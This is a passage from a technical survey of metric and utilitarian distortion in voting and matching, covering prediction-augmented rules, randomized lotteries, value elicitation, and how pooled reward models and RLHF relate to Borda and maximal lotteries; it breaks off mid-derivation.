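Suppose δ = 1/3 in the five-voter election and the prediction names C. Half of the total weight is divided according to first-place votes and the other half goes to C, so A weighs 1, B weighs 0.5 and C weighs 3.5. The three voters who rank C last have a combined weight of 3, so they can no longer block it. Voters 4 and 5 can block both A and B, so C wins even though a majority ranks it last. If δ were below 0.2, that majority could still block C.

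Whether this is a good outcome depends on distances that the rankings don't contain. Suppose A and B are practically at the same point, two units from C. If voters 1 to 3 are halfway between A and C, and the other two are at C, the voters' total distance is 3 to C and 7 to A or B. If voters 1 to 3 are at A and the other two are halfway, the total distance is 2 to A and 8 to C.

In general, the rule has

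$$\text{consistency}=\frac{3-\delta}{1+\delta}=1+2\mu, \qquad \text{robustness}=\frac{3+\delta}{1-\delta}=1+\frac{2}{\mu}.$$

The consistency result follows from the earlier proof. If ĉ is the best option x, a voter whose weight goes to ĉ likes the winner at least as much as x, so d(v,w) ≤ d(v,x), without the extra term 2d(v′,x). Only the share μ that comes from first places contributes that term, so the bound falls from 3 to 1 + 2μ. If ĉ is far from everyone, a voter's preference for the winner over ĉ puts only a weak limit on the voter's distance from the winner. The guarantee then depends entirely on the share μ, so it weakens as μ shrinks.

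With only two options, the rule chooses the predicted one unless a large enough majority prefers the other. The required majority is (1 + δ)/2.

| δ | Consistency | Robustness | Majority needed to overrule the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 1/5 | 2.33 | 4 | 60% |
| 1/3 | 2 | 5 | 67% |
| 1/2 | 1.67 | 7 | 75% |
| 4/5 | 1.22 | 19 | 90% |

As δ rises, trusting the prediction more brings smaller gains when it is correct and much larger losses when it is wrong. Raising δ from 0 to 1/3 lowers the worst-case bound for a correct prediction by 1 and raises the bound for a wrong prediction by 2. Raising it from 1/2 to 4/5 lowers the first bound by less than 0.5 and raises the second by 12.

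### Why no deterministic rule has a better trade-off

The two-option example that establishes the limit of 3 also proves that these numbers are optimal, once the two groups of voters can differ in size. Suppose a share s of the voters prefer option a to option b, and the prediction names b.

If the rule chooses a, the prediction that b is best may have been right. In the worst case, the supporters of a are halfway between the options and the supporters of b are at b, so the total distance to a is (2 − s)/s times the total distance to b. If the rule chooses b, the prediction may have been wrong. The supporters of a could be at a and the rest halfway between the options, and then the total distance to b is (1 + s)/(1 − s) times the total distance to a.

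With s = 2/3, these ratios are 2 and 5. If s is slightly below 2/3, the first ratio is above 2, so a rule with consistency 2 must choose b, and its ratio can then be arbitrarily close to 5. Setting s near (1 + δ)/2 gives the same result for every other δ.

A more detailed prediction would not help. Suppose it listed the distance between every voter and every option, and these distances matched the first arrangement. The second arrangement produces the same rankings, so the same tradeoff would remain between relying on the prediction and guarding against its errors. This argument applies only to distances, so predictions of numerical values under the unit-sum assumption need a separate analysis.

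### Predictions that are nearly right

Berger and colleagues measure the prediction error by how far the predicted option is from the best one, relative to the best option's average cost:

$$\eta=\frac{d(\hat c,x)}{\frac1n\sum_v d(v,x)}.$$

The distortion of their rule is then at most

$$\min\left\{\frac{3-\delta+2\delta\eta}{1+\delta},\ \frac{3+\delta}{1-\delta}\right\}.$$

For δ = 1/3, the first expression is 2 + η/2. The bound is therefore 2.5 at η = 1 and 4 at η = 4, and it stays at 5 from η = 6 onward.

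The formula has a simple interpretation. Following the prediction blindly gives a distortion of at most 1 + η, because each voter's distance to ĉ is at most their distance to x plus the distance between x and ĉ. Ignoring it gives at most 3. The first expression in the minimum equals

$$\mu\cdot 3+(1-\mu)(1+\eta),$$

a weighted average of the two. It is below 3 exactly when 1 + η is below 3, which means η < 2. The second expression is above 3 for every positive δ, so the hybrid guarantee beats the prediction-free one exactly when η is below 2, no matter how much the rule trusts the prediction.

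Following the prediction outright gives a better guarantee if η is known to be below 2, and ignoring it is better if η is known to be above 2. The hybrid rule is useful when neither is known. It has the same average guarantee as a biased coin toss between the two strategies but, unlike the coin toss, also limits the damage from a terrible prediction.

η is an imperfect measure of harm. Suppose half the voters are at each of two options. Both options have the same average cost, half the distance between them, so predicting either one is harmless. Yet η is 2 if the prediction names one option and the other is treated as the best. η can also be large when one option suits nearly everybody, because that option's average cost is close to zero and even a small distance between it and the predicted option produces a large η.

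### Matching on a line

A method can sometimes make full use of a correct prediction without weakening its worst-case guarantee. *Optimal Metric Distortion for Learning-Augmented Matching on the Line* (Hastings and Richter, 2026) studies how to assign n items to n people, one each, to minimize the total distance between people and their items. The people and items are all on a line, and only the people's rankings of the items are known. Without a prediction, the best deterministic distortion is again 3. Given a predicted assignment, the paper's method has consistency 1 and robustness 3.

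An example with two people and two items shows how this is possible. Item x is at position 0 and item y is at position 2, and both people prefer x. One person is next to x and the other is halfway between the items. Giving y to the person in the middle results in a total distance of about 1, while the opposite assignment results in about 3. We can't tell from the rankings who is in the middle, but neither assignment's total distance is ever more than three times the other's. The method can therefore follow the prediction.

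Larger problems leave the same kind of choice open. Rankings reveal the left-to-right order of some items, but not which side the outliers are on. Outliers are the items that everyone ranks below both ends of the central group. The method uses the prediction only to decide who gets the outliers, and it matches the remaining people and items in order. Hastings and Richter prove that matching the rest in order keeps the distortion within 3, however the outliers are assigned.

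They define η as the distortion of the predicted assignment, so a perfect prediction has η = 1 instead of 0, and their method guarantees a distortion of at most min{η, 3}. The lower bound of Berger and colleagues for voting also holds when voters and options are on a line, so the line does not explain the difference between the two results. In a close election with two options, the predicted option's total distance to the voters can already be almost three times the other's, so a rule that trusts the prediction any further has a distortion above 3.

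Nobody has shown that matching has this property in general spaces, where even the guarantees without predictions are much weaker. The best known distortion grew in proportion to the number of people until *Sublinear Metric Distortion for Matching* (2026) obtained slower growth.

### Better information and lotteries

People can also supply more than a ranking. Knowing the distances between options doesn't help by itself. In the two-option election, a rule given the exact distance between a and b still can't determine whether a's supporters are at a or halfway to b.

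*Improved Metric Distortion via Threshold Approvals* gets distortion below 3 with deterministic rules by also asking voters which options are acceptable to them, meaning within some threshold distance. A voter halfway between a and b can submit the same ranking as a voter located at a. But the first can approve both options while the second may approve only a, which shows that the second has the stronger preference. Unlike a prediction, approvals come from the voters themselves, so the guarantee doesn't depend on an untrusted source, though it does require voters to answer honestly and carefully.

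Lotteries can also get below 3, and recent work has improved them quickly. Frank (2026), in *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem*, reached 2.5 by mixing two rules with equal probability. One runs the simultaneous veto process and selects each option with probability proportional to its average score during the process. The other is a maximal lottery, which is an optimal randomized strategy in a game where two players each name an option and a random voter decides between them. In the five-voter election, B beats both A and C by majority, so the maximal lottery always selects B. The mixture selects B 67% of the time, A 19% and C 13%.

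Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) improved on Shah's bound of 2.1441 in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*. They proved that a randomized rule exists with distortion at most 2.1248, less than 0.013 above the lower bound of 2.11264. They also report that Shah has improved his own bound to roughly 2.136. Both approaches modify the game behind the maximal lottery. One player draws several options from a lottery, and the opponent's single option wins only if the random voter prefers it to all of them. If the voter prefers it to a share r of the lottery, it beats k draws with probability r^k. Cai and colleagues replace r^k with other increasing functions of r and look for one that gives low distortion. The main ideas for their analysis came from the language models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers verified part of the proof by computer.

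These rules need full rankings. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) collects the limits for randomized rules with less information.

| What the rule receives | Best possible distortion of a randomized rule |
|---|---|
| Which option has a majority in each pair | 4 |
| The share of voters on each side in each pair | 3 |
| Combined rankings of every three options | 7/3, about 2.33 |
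| Every voter's full ranking | Between 2.11264 and 2.1248 |

Preference data for language models usually consist of pairwise comparisons, which correspond at best to the second row. Asking people to rank three answers at a time would allow a better guarantee, even without a prediction.

A hybrid rule therefore has to compete with a fairly strong alternative. To guarantee a distortion below 2.1248 when the prediction is correct, a deterministic hybrid must have a robustness above 4.5. A lottery can also use the prediction, for example by choosing with equal probability between the rule of Berger and colleagues with δ = 1/3 and the rule of Cai and colleagues. Its expected cost is the average of the two rules' expected costs, so its distortion is at most 2.07 if the prediction is correct and 3.57 if it is wrong. A deterministic rule with the same consistency would have a robustness of about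 4.7, so the trade-off in the earlier table is not optimal once lotteries are allowed.

### What a reward model would have to satisfy

A reward model only has to supply its highest-scoring answer as ĉ, so it doesn't matter that the scores have no natural zero. The guarantees don't weaken as the list of candidate answers grows, but they only compare the chosen answer with the best one on the list.

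The nomination must also contain information that the rankings lack. If developers fitted the reward model only to the same voters' rankings, the circularity objection would apply, and the hybrid rule would be a deterministic rule based on rankings, with a distortion of at least 3. The distance between the nominated answer and the best one also has to be at most twice the voters' average distance to the best one. Nobody can check this from the rankings, because η depends on the unknown distances.

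The most demanding requirement is that people's costs behave like distances. Kizilkaya and Kempe write the condition as

$$d(v,c)\le d(v,c')+d(v',c')+d(v',c)$$

for any two voters and any two options. If v is happy with c′, and v′ is happy with both c′ and c, then v can't be very unhappy with c. This is plausible when answers differ in political standpoint or in tone, and people prefer those closest to their own.

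It fails easily elsewhere. Suppose 60% of users read both English and Spanish and very slightly prefer a Spanish answer, while the other 40% read only English. On average, users lose almost nothing with the English answer, while the Spanish one is useless to 40% of them. Plurality Veto picks the Spanish answer because with two options it follows the majority, and its distortion has no upper limit. With δ = 1/3, the hybrid rule would pick the English answer if the reward model named it, since 60% is less than the two thirds needed to overrule the prediction, but 70% bilingual users would be enough to overrule it.

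Cai and colleagues defend the metric model on different grounds. A rule with low distortion has to perform well in every space that fits the rankings, so they treat the guarantee less as a claim about real preferences than as evidence that the rule doesn't behave unreasonably. That is a fair reason to prefer one voting rule to another, but a weaker reason to rely on a figure such as 5 as a limit on the harm from a bad reward model, because the figure holds only if the distances exist. The proofs also assume every ranking is correct, so voters who make mistakes need a separate analysis.

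## Worst-case theorems when the prediction supplies numerical values

When costs are distances, a deterministic rule can reach its best possible trade-off using a prediction that names just one option. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved that under the unit-sum assumption, such a prediction is nearly useless to a deterministic rule, and even a complete table of predicted values, one for each person and option, helps only to a limited degree. They also designed a rule that uses such a table as well as possible, up to constant factors. They compare it with plurality, whose distortion of order m² is the best a deterministic rule can guarantee from rankings of m options.

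### Two impossibility results from one election

Every voter ranks option o second, and the other m − 1 options share the first places equally. The predicted best option is o.

The argument that limits deterministic rules without a prediction still applies. A rule with bounded robustness can't elect the predicted option o, which may be worth nothing to anyone, so it must elect some option w that some voters rank first. But the prediction is correct if those voters value all options equally and everyone else splits their value equally between their favorite and o. With ten options, o is then worth 41 times as much as w, and for large m the ratio approaches m²/2. So a deterministic rule that is given only the name of the best option can't improve on order m² unless its losses are unbounded when the name is wrong.

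A table of predicted values would have shown that the supporters of w were indifferent. Suppose the rule receives a full table. In the same election, the table gives every voter a value of 1/2 for their favorite and 1/2 for o. If the table is right, o has a total value of n/2 and every other option has n/(2(m − 1)), so electing any other option gives a total m − 1 times smaller than the best. If the table is wrong and voters care only about their first choices, electing o again yields nothing. A deterministic rule with bounded robustness therefore can't elect o here, so its consistency is at least m − 1. With ten options, such a rule can't guarantee more than a ninth of the best total, even with a perfect forecast of everyone's values.

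The difficulty is that the best option may be nobody's favorite, and only a first place proves that an option is worth anything.

### Balancing predicted value against first places

The hybrid rule needs only one number from each voter's row of the table, the predicted value of the voter's top-ranked option. It has a parameter λ between 1 and m.

1. For each option x, add up the predicted values that its first-place supporters have for it. Call the sum s(x).
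2. Keep every option whose sum is at least 1/λ of the highest sum.
3. Among these, elect the option with the most first places.

Here is an election with ten voters and three options.

| Option | First places | Predicted value to each supporter | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| b | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| c | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With λ = 1, only b survives the second step, so b wins. With λ = 2, the cut-off is 1.8, so a also survives and wins because it has five first places.

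If the predicted values are correct, b is the best option and is worth between 1.9 and 2.8 times as much as a, depending on how voters divide the rest of their value. If the predictions are worthless, a could be worth up to 5.1 times as much as b, and b up to 3.7 times as much as a. The higher λ therefore gives up some value when the prediction is good but limits the loss when it is bad.

**Consistency is at most λm.** No voter values any option more than their favorite, so the best option's total value is at most the sum of all voters' values for their favorites. With correct predictions, this sum equals the total of s(x) over all m options, which is at most m times the highest s(x). The winner's s(x) is at least 1/λ of the highest, and its total value is at least its s(x).

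**Robustness is at most m³/λ.** Let f(x) be the number of first places of x, w the winner and t the option with the highest predicted sum. An option that survives the second step has at most f(w) first places. For an option y that doesn't survive,

$$\frac{f(y)}{m} \le s(y) < \frac{s(t)}{\lambda} \le \frac{f(t)}{\lambda} \le \frac{f(w)}{\lambda},$$

because a predicted value for a favorite lies between 1/m and 1, however wrong it is. Each of the m options thus has at most (m/λ)·f(w) first places, and together they have n, so n ≤ (m²/λ)·f(w). The best option is worth at most n and the winner at least f(w)/m, which gives the ratio m³/λ.

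For ten options the guarantees are as follows.

| λ | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| √10 ≈ 3.16 | 31.6 | 316 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |

Changing λ divides one of the two numbers by some factor and multiplies the other by the same factor. At λ = m, the option with the most first-place rankings always survives the second step, so the rule is plurality.

The trade-off disappears when there are fewer voters (n) than options (m), as is usual with language models. Any winner has at least one first place and is worth at least 1/m, so robustness is at most nm. Only options with first places contribute to the sums, so consistency at λ = 1 is at most n. If five people rank 100 answers, the rule has consistency at most 5 and robustness at most 500. The same reasoning gives plurality the same bound of 500, so the prediction helps without weakening the worst-case guarantee.

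### Why no deterministic rule has a better trade-off

With many voters, the numbers in the table are optimal up to constant factors. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove this with an election in which every voter again ranks the same option, a, second. Half of the other options are "small", with λm first-place supporters each, and half are "large", with m² each. Under the prediction, a small option's supporters divide their value equally between that option and a, while a large option's supporters spread theirs thinly over their favorite, a and all the small options.

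If this table is correct, a has a total value of order λm² and a large option has only order m, so a rule with consistency better than order λm must avoid the large options. It also cannot elect a, because nobody ranks a first and a may therefore be worth nothing. The rule must then elect a small option. But if the table is wrong, the λm supporters of that option may be indifferent, so that the option is worth only λ in total, while everyone else splits their value between their favorite and a. Then a is worth order m³, and the ratio is of order m³/λ.

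The rule in this proof may use the whole table. The hybrid rule uses only the first-place values, and the proof shows that using the rest could improve its guarantees by at most a constant factor.

### Predictions that are partly right

Between a perfect prediction and a worthless one, the distortion of the hybrid rule is at most mηρ. Both symbols refer to how far an option's first-place sum falls short of the highest one. For true values v and predicted values v̂, write

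$$\rho(x\mid v)=\frac{\max_y s_v(y)}{s_v(x)}, \qquad \eta=\max_{x}\ \max\left\{\frac{\rho(x\mid v)}{\rho(x\mid \hat v)},\,1\right\},$$

where the first maximum in η covers the options that survive the second step. In the bound, ρ is the winner's predicted shortfall, ρ(w | v̂), which lies between 1 and λ. The prediction error η is the largest factor by which a surviving option's true shortfall exceeds the predicted one.

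The bound is better than plurality's m² when ηρ is below m. In the ten-voter election with λ = 1, b wins and ρ is 1, so the hybrid guarantee is better when η is below 3. Suppose a is actually worth 0.8 to each of its supporters and b only 0.4 to each of its own. The true sums are 4.0 for a and 1.6 for b, so η is 2.5. The bound is then 7.5, below plurality's 9, even though the prediction ranked the two options in the wrong order. If a were worth 1 to each of its supporters and b 1/3, η would be 3.75 and the bound would be 11.25, above plurality's 9.

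This measure of error depends only on ratios, so overstating every value by 20% doesn't change it. Mistakes about lower-ranked options don't affect it either. The measure can't be computed beforehand because it involves the true values. Since η and ρ are at least 1, the bound never falls below m.

### Tossing a coin

Randomization makes it much easier to get good bounds on both consistency and robustness. A rule can toss a fair coin, electing the predicted best option on heads and using an ordinal rule with distortion D on tails. Since no option has negative value, the consistency is at most 2 and the robustness at most 2D. With ten options and plurality as the ordinal rule, these bounds are 2 and 200, compared with 10 and 1,000 for the deterministic hybrid with λ = 1. If the ordinal rule is instead the best lottery based on rankings, the robustness is only of order √m. A biased coin with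 probability p of heads gives bounds of 1/p and D/(1 − p), so p = 0.9 lowers the consistency bound to about 1.11 and raises the robustness bound to 10D.

The coin also makes the simplest type of prediction usable, because heads requires only the name of the best option. A deterministic rule couldn't use that name at all. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues consider only deterministic rules because the fair coin already comes within a factor of 2 of the ideal on both sides.

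With costs, the coin gives no such protection. Suppose the best option has an average cost of 1, the ordinal rule picks one with a cost of 3, and a wrong prediction leads to one with a cost of 1,000. The fair coin then has an expected cost of 501.5. Making heads less likely does not solve the problem, because a sufficiently bad option dominates the average at any fixed positive probability.

Even when the prediction supplies numerical values, the guarantee is an average over coin tosses. Someone who makes one irreversible decision based on a wrong prediction still has a 50% chance of getting a worthless option. The average is a more sensible target for a system that answers many similar requests.

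### Assigning items instead of electing an option

In one-sided matching, where n people each receive one of n items, deterministic rules can use predicted values without weakening their worst-case guarantee. With rankings alone, they can achieve a distortion of order n². Given a full table of predicted values, the method of Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues has consistency 1 and keeps robustness at order n².

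The method chooses an assignment with the highest predicted total in which at least one person gets their favorite item. If nobody does at first, each person points to whoever holds their favorite, and following the arrows eventually forms a loop. Everyone in the loop can then take their favorite, while the others keep what they have. The swap can't lower the predicted total, because the predictions agree with the rankings. Somebody now holds an item worth at least 1/n to them, and no assignment is worth more than n in total, so the ratio of the best possible total to the one achieved is at most n².

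Voting has no comparable swap. If the best option is nobody's favorite, there may be no equally good option that somebody ranks first.

A shorter prediction helps less. If the table covers only each person's top k items, the method treats the other values as zero and has consistency n/k + 2. With 100 people and ten predicted values each, the consistency is 12. The robustness stays at n², and no deterministic method can improve the order of either number. The distortion is of order (n/k)·η, capped at n², where η is the factor by which the predicted top-k assignment falls short of the one based on the true top-k values.

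Hastings and Richter prove a similar guarantee for distances on a line, with consistency 1 and robustness 3. It holds for the sum of the k largest distances, for every k, so it covers the people with the worst assignments as well as the total distance.

### Using a pooled reward model

The theorems require a separate set of values for each person. The values must be non-negative, add up to 1, and follow the same order as that person's ranking. A reward model trained on everyone's comparisons gives each answer a single score, so its scores violate the ordering requirement for anyone who ranks the answers differently.

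The scores have no fixed zero, and a Bradley-Terry fit doesn't determine how to convert them into unit-sum values, so any conversion is partly arbitrary. For scores of 3, 2 and 0, dividing each by their sum gives the top answer a value of 0.6, while applying the exponential function to the scores first gives it 0.71.

The order is easier to repair, using a procedure called isotonic regression. It lists each person's converted values in the order of that person's ranking and, wherever a value is higher than the one above it, replaces both with their average. It repeats this, averaging over whole groups, until the values no longer rise down the list. If the model gives 0.5 to a, 0.2 to b and 0.3 to c, the repaired values depend on the person's ranking.

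| Ranking | Model's values in that order | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| a, c, b | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| a, b, c | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
| c, a, b | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
| b, c, a | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

As a side effect, shown in the last row, the repair treats a person who contradicts the model as someone who hardly cares. If five people have that ranking and four rank a first, b's sum is 1.67 and a's is 2.0. With λ = 1, a wins against a majority only because the majority disagrees with the reward model. If λ is 1.2 or more, b wins.

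The robustness guarantee of m³/λ still holds after the repair, because its proof uses only the fact that the predicted value of a favorite lies between 1/m and 1, which remains true after averaging. The bound mηρ also still holds, but nobody has shown that an accurate reward model makes η small.

The main loss is the consistency bound of λm. It applies if the repaired values match every person's true values, which a pooled model can hardly achieve. Even knowing the population's average values exactly isn't enough. In an example with 92 people and ten options, twelve people rank w first, eight other options have ten first-place supporters each, and everyone ranks o second. The supporters of w value all ten options equally, while everyone else splits their value equally between their favorite and o. A model that knows the exact averages gives 0.448 to o, 0.013 to w and 0.067 to each of the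 others. The repair averages o's value with that of each person's favorite, so w is now worth 0.23 to each of its supporters, and the other eight favorites are worth 0.26 to theirs. Summed over first-place supporters, w gets 2.8 and each of the eight gets 2.6. At λ = 1 the rule therefore elects w, although o is worth 34 times as much and the consistency bound is 10.

Following the model's top score would have achieved the best total in this case, and the coin toss would have secured half of it. The coin toss therefore suits a pooled reward model better than the deterministic hybrid does, as long as the model estimates average values. A model fitted to pooled comparisons often doesn't, because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens.

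### Asking people for a few numbers

Developers can also ask people for some of the missing values. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) studied deterministic rules that use all the rankings and each person's answers to a few numerical questions. These questions can be about what an option is worth, or whether one option is at least d times as good as another.

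The obvious approach is to ask everyone for the values of their top q options and elect the option with the highest reported total. With m options, the distortion is at most 1 + (m − 1)/q, which is 10.9 for 100 options and ten questions. Binary search uses questions more efficiently. For each person, it finds the lowest-ranked option still worth at least a certain fraction of the favorite. Each answer halves the remaining part of the ranking, so 100 options take about seven questions. The rule then counts all options between the favorite and that point as equally good. Order log m questions per person reduce the distortion to order √m, and order (log m)² questions reduce it to a constant.

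Two well-chosen questions per person can achieve a lot by themselves. *Don't Roll the Dice, Ask Twice* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for matching that first asks everyone what their favorite item is worth. To choose the second question, it makes √n imaginary copies of each item and lets people take turns picking the best copy left. Each person then states the value of the item they picked. The method treats every other value as zero and chooses the assignment with the highest total.

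Its distortion is at most 1 + 2√n. In the ideal assignment, the items whose values people reported are together worth at most the reported total of the chosen assignment, which accounts for the 1. The people who did not report a value for their ideal item fall into two groups. The first group took items they like at least as much as their ideal ones. At most √n of them took any given item, so their ideal items are together worth at most √n times the reported total. The second group took items they like less than their ideal ones, so all √n copies of each of those ideal items had already been taken. This group has at most √n people, and each values their ideal item no more than their favorite, whose value they reported, so their ideal items are also together worth at most √n times the reported total.

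*Every Bit Helps* (Ebadian and Shah, 2025) extended this to any fixed number of questions and to voting. With q questions per person, the distortion is of order min(n, m)^(1/q), and no deterministic rule does better. For 100 people and 100 options, ignoring constants, the distortion is 100 with one question, 10 with two, 4.6 with three and 3.2 with four. A deterministic rule with a complete but untrusted table of predicted values can't get below 99 without risking unbounded losses, so in the worst case two reliable answers per person help more than the whole table.

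These results replace the unit-sum assumption with another demanding one. Everyone must answer on the same scale, since a person who reports 100 counts a hundred times as much as one who reports 1. Honest mistakes are less of a problem. Amanatidis and colleagues show that if every answer is within a constant factor of the truth, only the constants in the guarantees change. If the errors can be any size, the answers are no better than predictions.

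Even fewer questions may be enough in typical cases. According to *Beyond the worst case* (2023), asking each person one question leaves a worst-case distortion of at least order √m, but the average distortion is constant when people's values are drawn at random from a binary distribution.

Combining reliable answers with predictions has limited benefit. Suppose people reliably report values of 1/2, 1/4 and so on for their top k options, and the prediction divides the remaining value equally between the next two. Everyone ranks o as the lower of those two, and the other options share the higher positions evenly. If the prediction is right, o is worth (m − 1)/(2^(k+1) − 1) times as much as any other option. If it is wrong, the option each person ranks just above o may hold all the remaining value, leaving o worth nothing. With m = 100 options, the best possible consistency for a rule with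 bounded robustness is therefore at least 33 after one reliable value, 14 after two and 6.6 after three. The benefit depends on which questions people answer, because values from the top of the ranking don't establish whether an option that everybody ranks fairly high is worth anything.

All these methods also assume complete rankings. *Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons* notes that learning one person's full ranking of m options takes on the order of m log₂ m comparisons, or more than 600 for 100 options, whereas people in RLHF make far fewer. If each person makes only t comparisons, the best possible distortion in the metric model is of order m/t. If each person answers only ten questions, those answers may therefore have to supply both the ranking and the numerical values.

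### Predictions that save questions

A prediction can reduce the number of questions without affecting whether the final answer is correct. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) look for a lottery over options that gives every person at least their own minimum expected value. The algorithm can only ask individual people whether they accept a proposed lottery.

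In one example, three people each reject at least one of three options, and no option is acceptable to all, but a lottery with probabilities of 25%, 60% and 15% satisfies everyone. Without a prediction, the algorithm proposes a lottery that fits everything it has learned so far and asks people one by one whether they accept it. When someone rejects it, the algorithm uses a series of binary searches to find exactly which lotteries that person would accept, then makes a new proposal. These searches account for most of the questions, on the order of m·log(1/ε) per person, where ε is the precision of people's values.

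A prediction can supply either a suggested lottery or a list of people ordered by how demanding they are likely to be. If all n people accept the suggested lottery, the search ends after n questions. If somebody rejects it, the algorithm can still start its binary searches from the suggestion, and fewer questions remain the closer it is to the person's limit. With an ordered list, questioning the most demanding people first can produce a proposal that satisfies the rest, so the algorithm has to question only a few people in detail. With bad predictions, the number of questions is at most a constant factor higher than the worst case without any.

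The result is correct either way, because people approve the lottery themselves. A faulty reward model in this role would waste their time but could not lead to an option that someone finds unacceptable. The savings are limited, though, because when there are many more people than options, any algorithm that must stay correct even when the advice is bad still needs a number of questions proportional to the number of people.

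The method also solves a different problem from minimizing distortion. Accept-or-reject answers show a person's values only relative to that person's own minimum, so they don't show whether one person's gain outweighs another's loss. A unanimously acceptable lottery may have a low average value, and a single demanding person can prevent any agreement. Choo and colleagues assume exact answers and leave noisy ones to future work.

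## Theorems for reward models fitted to noisy comparisons

The guarantees for the hybrid rules assume correct rankings, but people who compare a language model's answers sometimes pick the one they value less. Gölz and colleagues model these mistakes by assuming that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and their bounds depend on how noisy the choices are.

### Users, comparisons and a limit on the policy

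In their model, each user in a large population assigns every possible answer to one prompt a value between 0 and 1. This is a weaker assumption than unit-sum, whose values also lie in that range. Users compare pairs of answers, and both answers in a pair are independent draws from a distribution μ. Everyone chooses with the same β. A training method sees the pooled comparisons and outputs a policy π, which has to stay close to the reference policy:

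$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\tau.$$

Distortion is now the highest average value any policy within this limit could reach, divided by the average value of the policy the method outputs. The worst case covers all populations, reference policies and limits, as the number of users grows without bound.

Developers normally subtract a penalty for diverging from the reference policy instead of setting a fixed limit on the divergence. A policy that is optimal under the penalty is also optimal under a limit equal to its own divergence, so an upper bound for one version carries over to the other. The theoretical model treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out how a reward model generalizes from one prompt to another.

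### Why a pooled reward model picks the Borda winner

An answer's Borda score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With p(x ≻ y) for the share of choices between x and y that go to x, and p(x ≻ x) = 1/2, the score approaches

$$\mathrm{BC}(x)=\sum_y \mu(y)\,p(x\succ y)$$

as comparisons accumulate. If all opponents are equally common, the ordering is the same as under the Borda rule for full rankings.

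At the maximum-likelihood fit, the reward model predicts exactly as many wins for each answer as the answer really had. This gives

$$\sum_y \mu(y)\,\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big)=\mathrm{BC}(x).$$

The left side is the same increasing function of r(x) for every answer, so ranking the answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score. Siththaranjan and co-authors pointed out this connection in 2023. If nothing keeps the policy close to the reference, RLHF eventually always gives the answer with the highest reward, which is the Borda winner. DPO does the same, because a change of variables turns its loss into the reward model's loss.

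The formula also shows that the winner depends on μ. An answer can score highly because it does well against the answers that happen to be common in the data.

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, works without a reward model. Imagine that two policies each write an answer and a random user picks the better one. NLHF looks for a policy that wins at least half of these contests against every other policy within the limit:

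$$\pi_{\text{NLHF}}\in\arg\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}\ \mathbb{E}_{x_1\sim\pi_1,\;x_2\sim\pi_2}\big[p(x_1\succ x_2)-p(x_2\succ x_1)\big].$$

Such a policy always exists, because both players have the same choices and neither can have an advantage. Without the limit, it is the maximal lottery, which Frank used in the metric model. If three answers beat each other in a cycle, the lottery gives each of them some probability.

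### A lower bound for ordinal rules

How well can any method do with such data? The answer depends on the quantity

$$\kappa=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.53 for β = 5. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes a single comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below κ once the number of answers is large. The bound measures the loss in their population where every option wins exactly half of its comparisons.

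Suppose β = 5 and 20% of users value answer a at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80% value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Then a wins

$$0.2\times0.993+0.8\times0.378\approx0.50$$

of its comparisons, and so does every other answer. The average value of a is 0.20, but among many answers a rule that has to guess will almost always pick one worth 0.08. The ratio is 2.5, and it rises to 2.53 as the minority shrinks and the majority's values fall toward zero.

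When each user makes two or more comparisons, the proof covers only rules that choose a Condorcet loser with probability at most 1/m, where m is the number of answers. A Condorcet loser is an answer that loses to every other by majority. Borda and maximal lotteries both meet this condition. A rule that examines how one user's comparisons relate to each other might avoid the bound, as repeated questions do in the 25%/75% example.

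Less noise, meaning a higher β, makes the guarantee worse because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens much more at large differences in value, which hides strong preferences. When β is low, the curve is almost straight over the range of possible differences, so win rates are nearly proportional to average differences in value. Gölz and colleagues suggest that a plausible β is about 4.6, which makes κ 2.34. At that β, users prefer the worst possible answer to the best possible one 1% of the time.

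Very noisy choices increase the error from a finite sample, an effect that disappears in the limit of infinite data. This error is proportional to 1/β, and with one comparison per user it is also inversely proportional to the frequency of the rarest answer. With 100 equally common answers and β = 1, the bound is informative only when the number of users is well above 10,000. The amount of data needed to reach the bound grows with the number of answers, even though the bound itself does not.

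The ratio also exaggerates some losses. In the example, choosing the wrong answer loses 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and as the ratio approaches its maximum, the loss approaches zero because every answer becomes nearly worthless on average. The largest absolute loss in this family of examples is about 0.21. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) attribute the problem to the fact that users in this model respond to differences in value, while distortion measures a ratio. If everyone values one answer at 0.1 and another at 0, the ratio of their values is infinite, but with β = 5 the worthless answer still wins 38% of comparisons.

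### Upper bounds from two straight lines

If choice probabilities were a linear function of values, pooled win rates would reveal which answer has the highest average value. They aren't, but we can enclose the curve between two straight lines. Let s = σ(β) − 1/2, the advantage in win rate that comes from the largest possible difference in value. For a difference t between 0 and 1,

$$s\,t\ \le\ \sigma(\beta t)-\tfrac12\ \le\ \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,t.$$

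The upper line is the tangent at zero and the lower one connects the two ends of the curve. For negative differences the two lines swap roles. Averaging over users, with U(x) for the average value of x, gives

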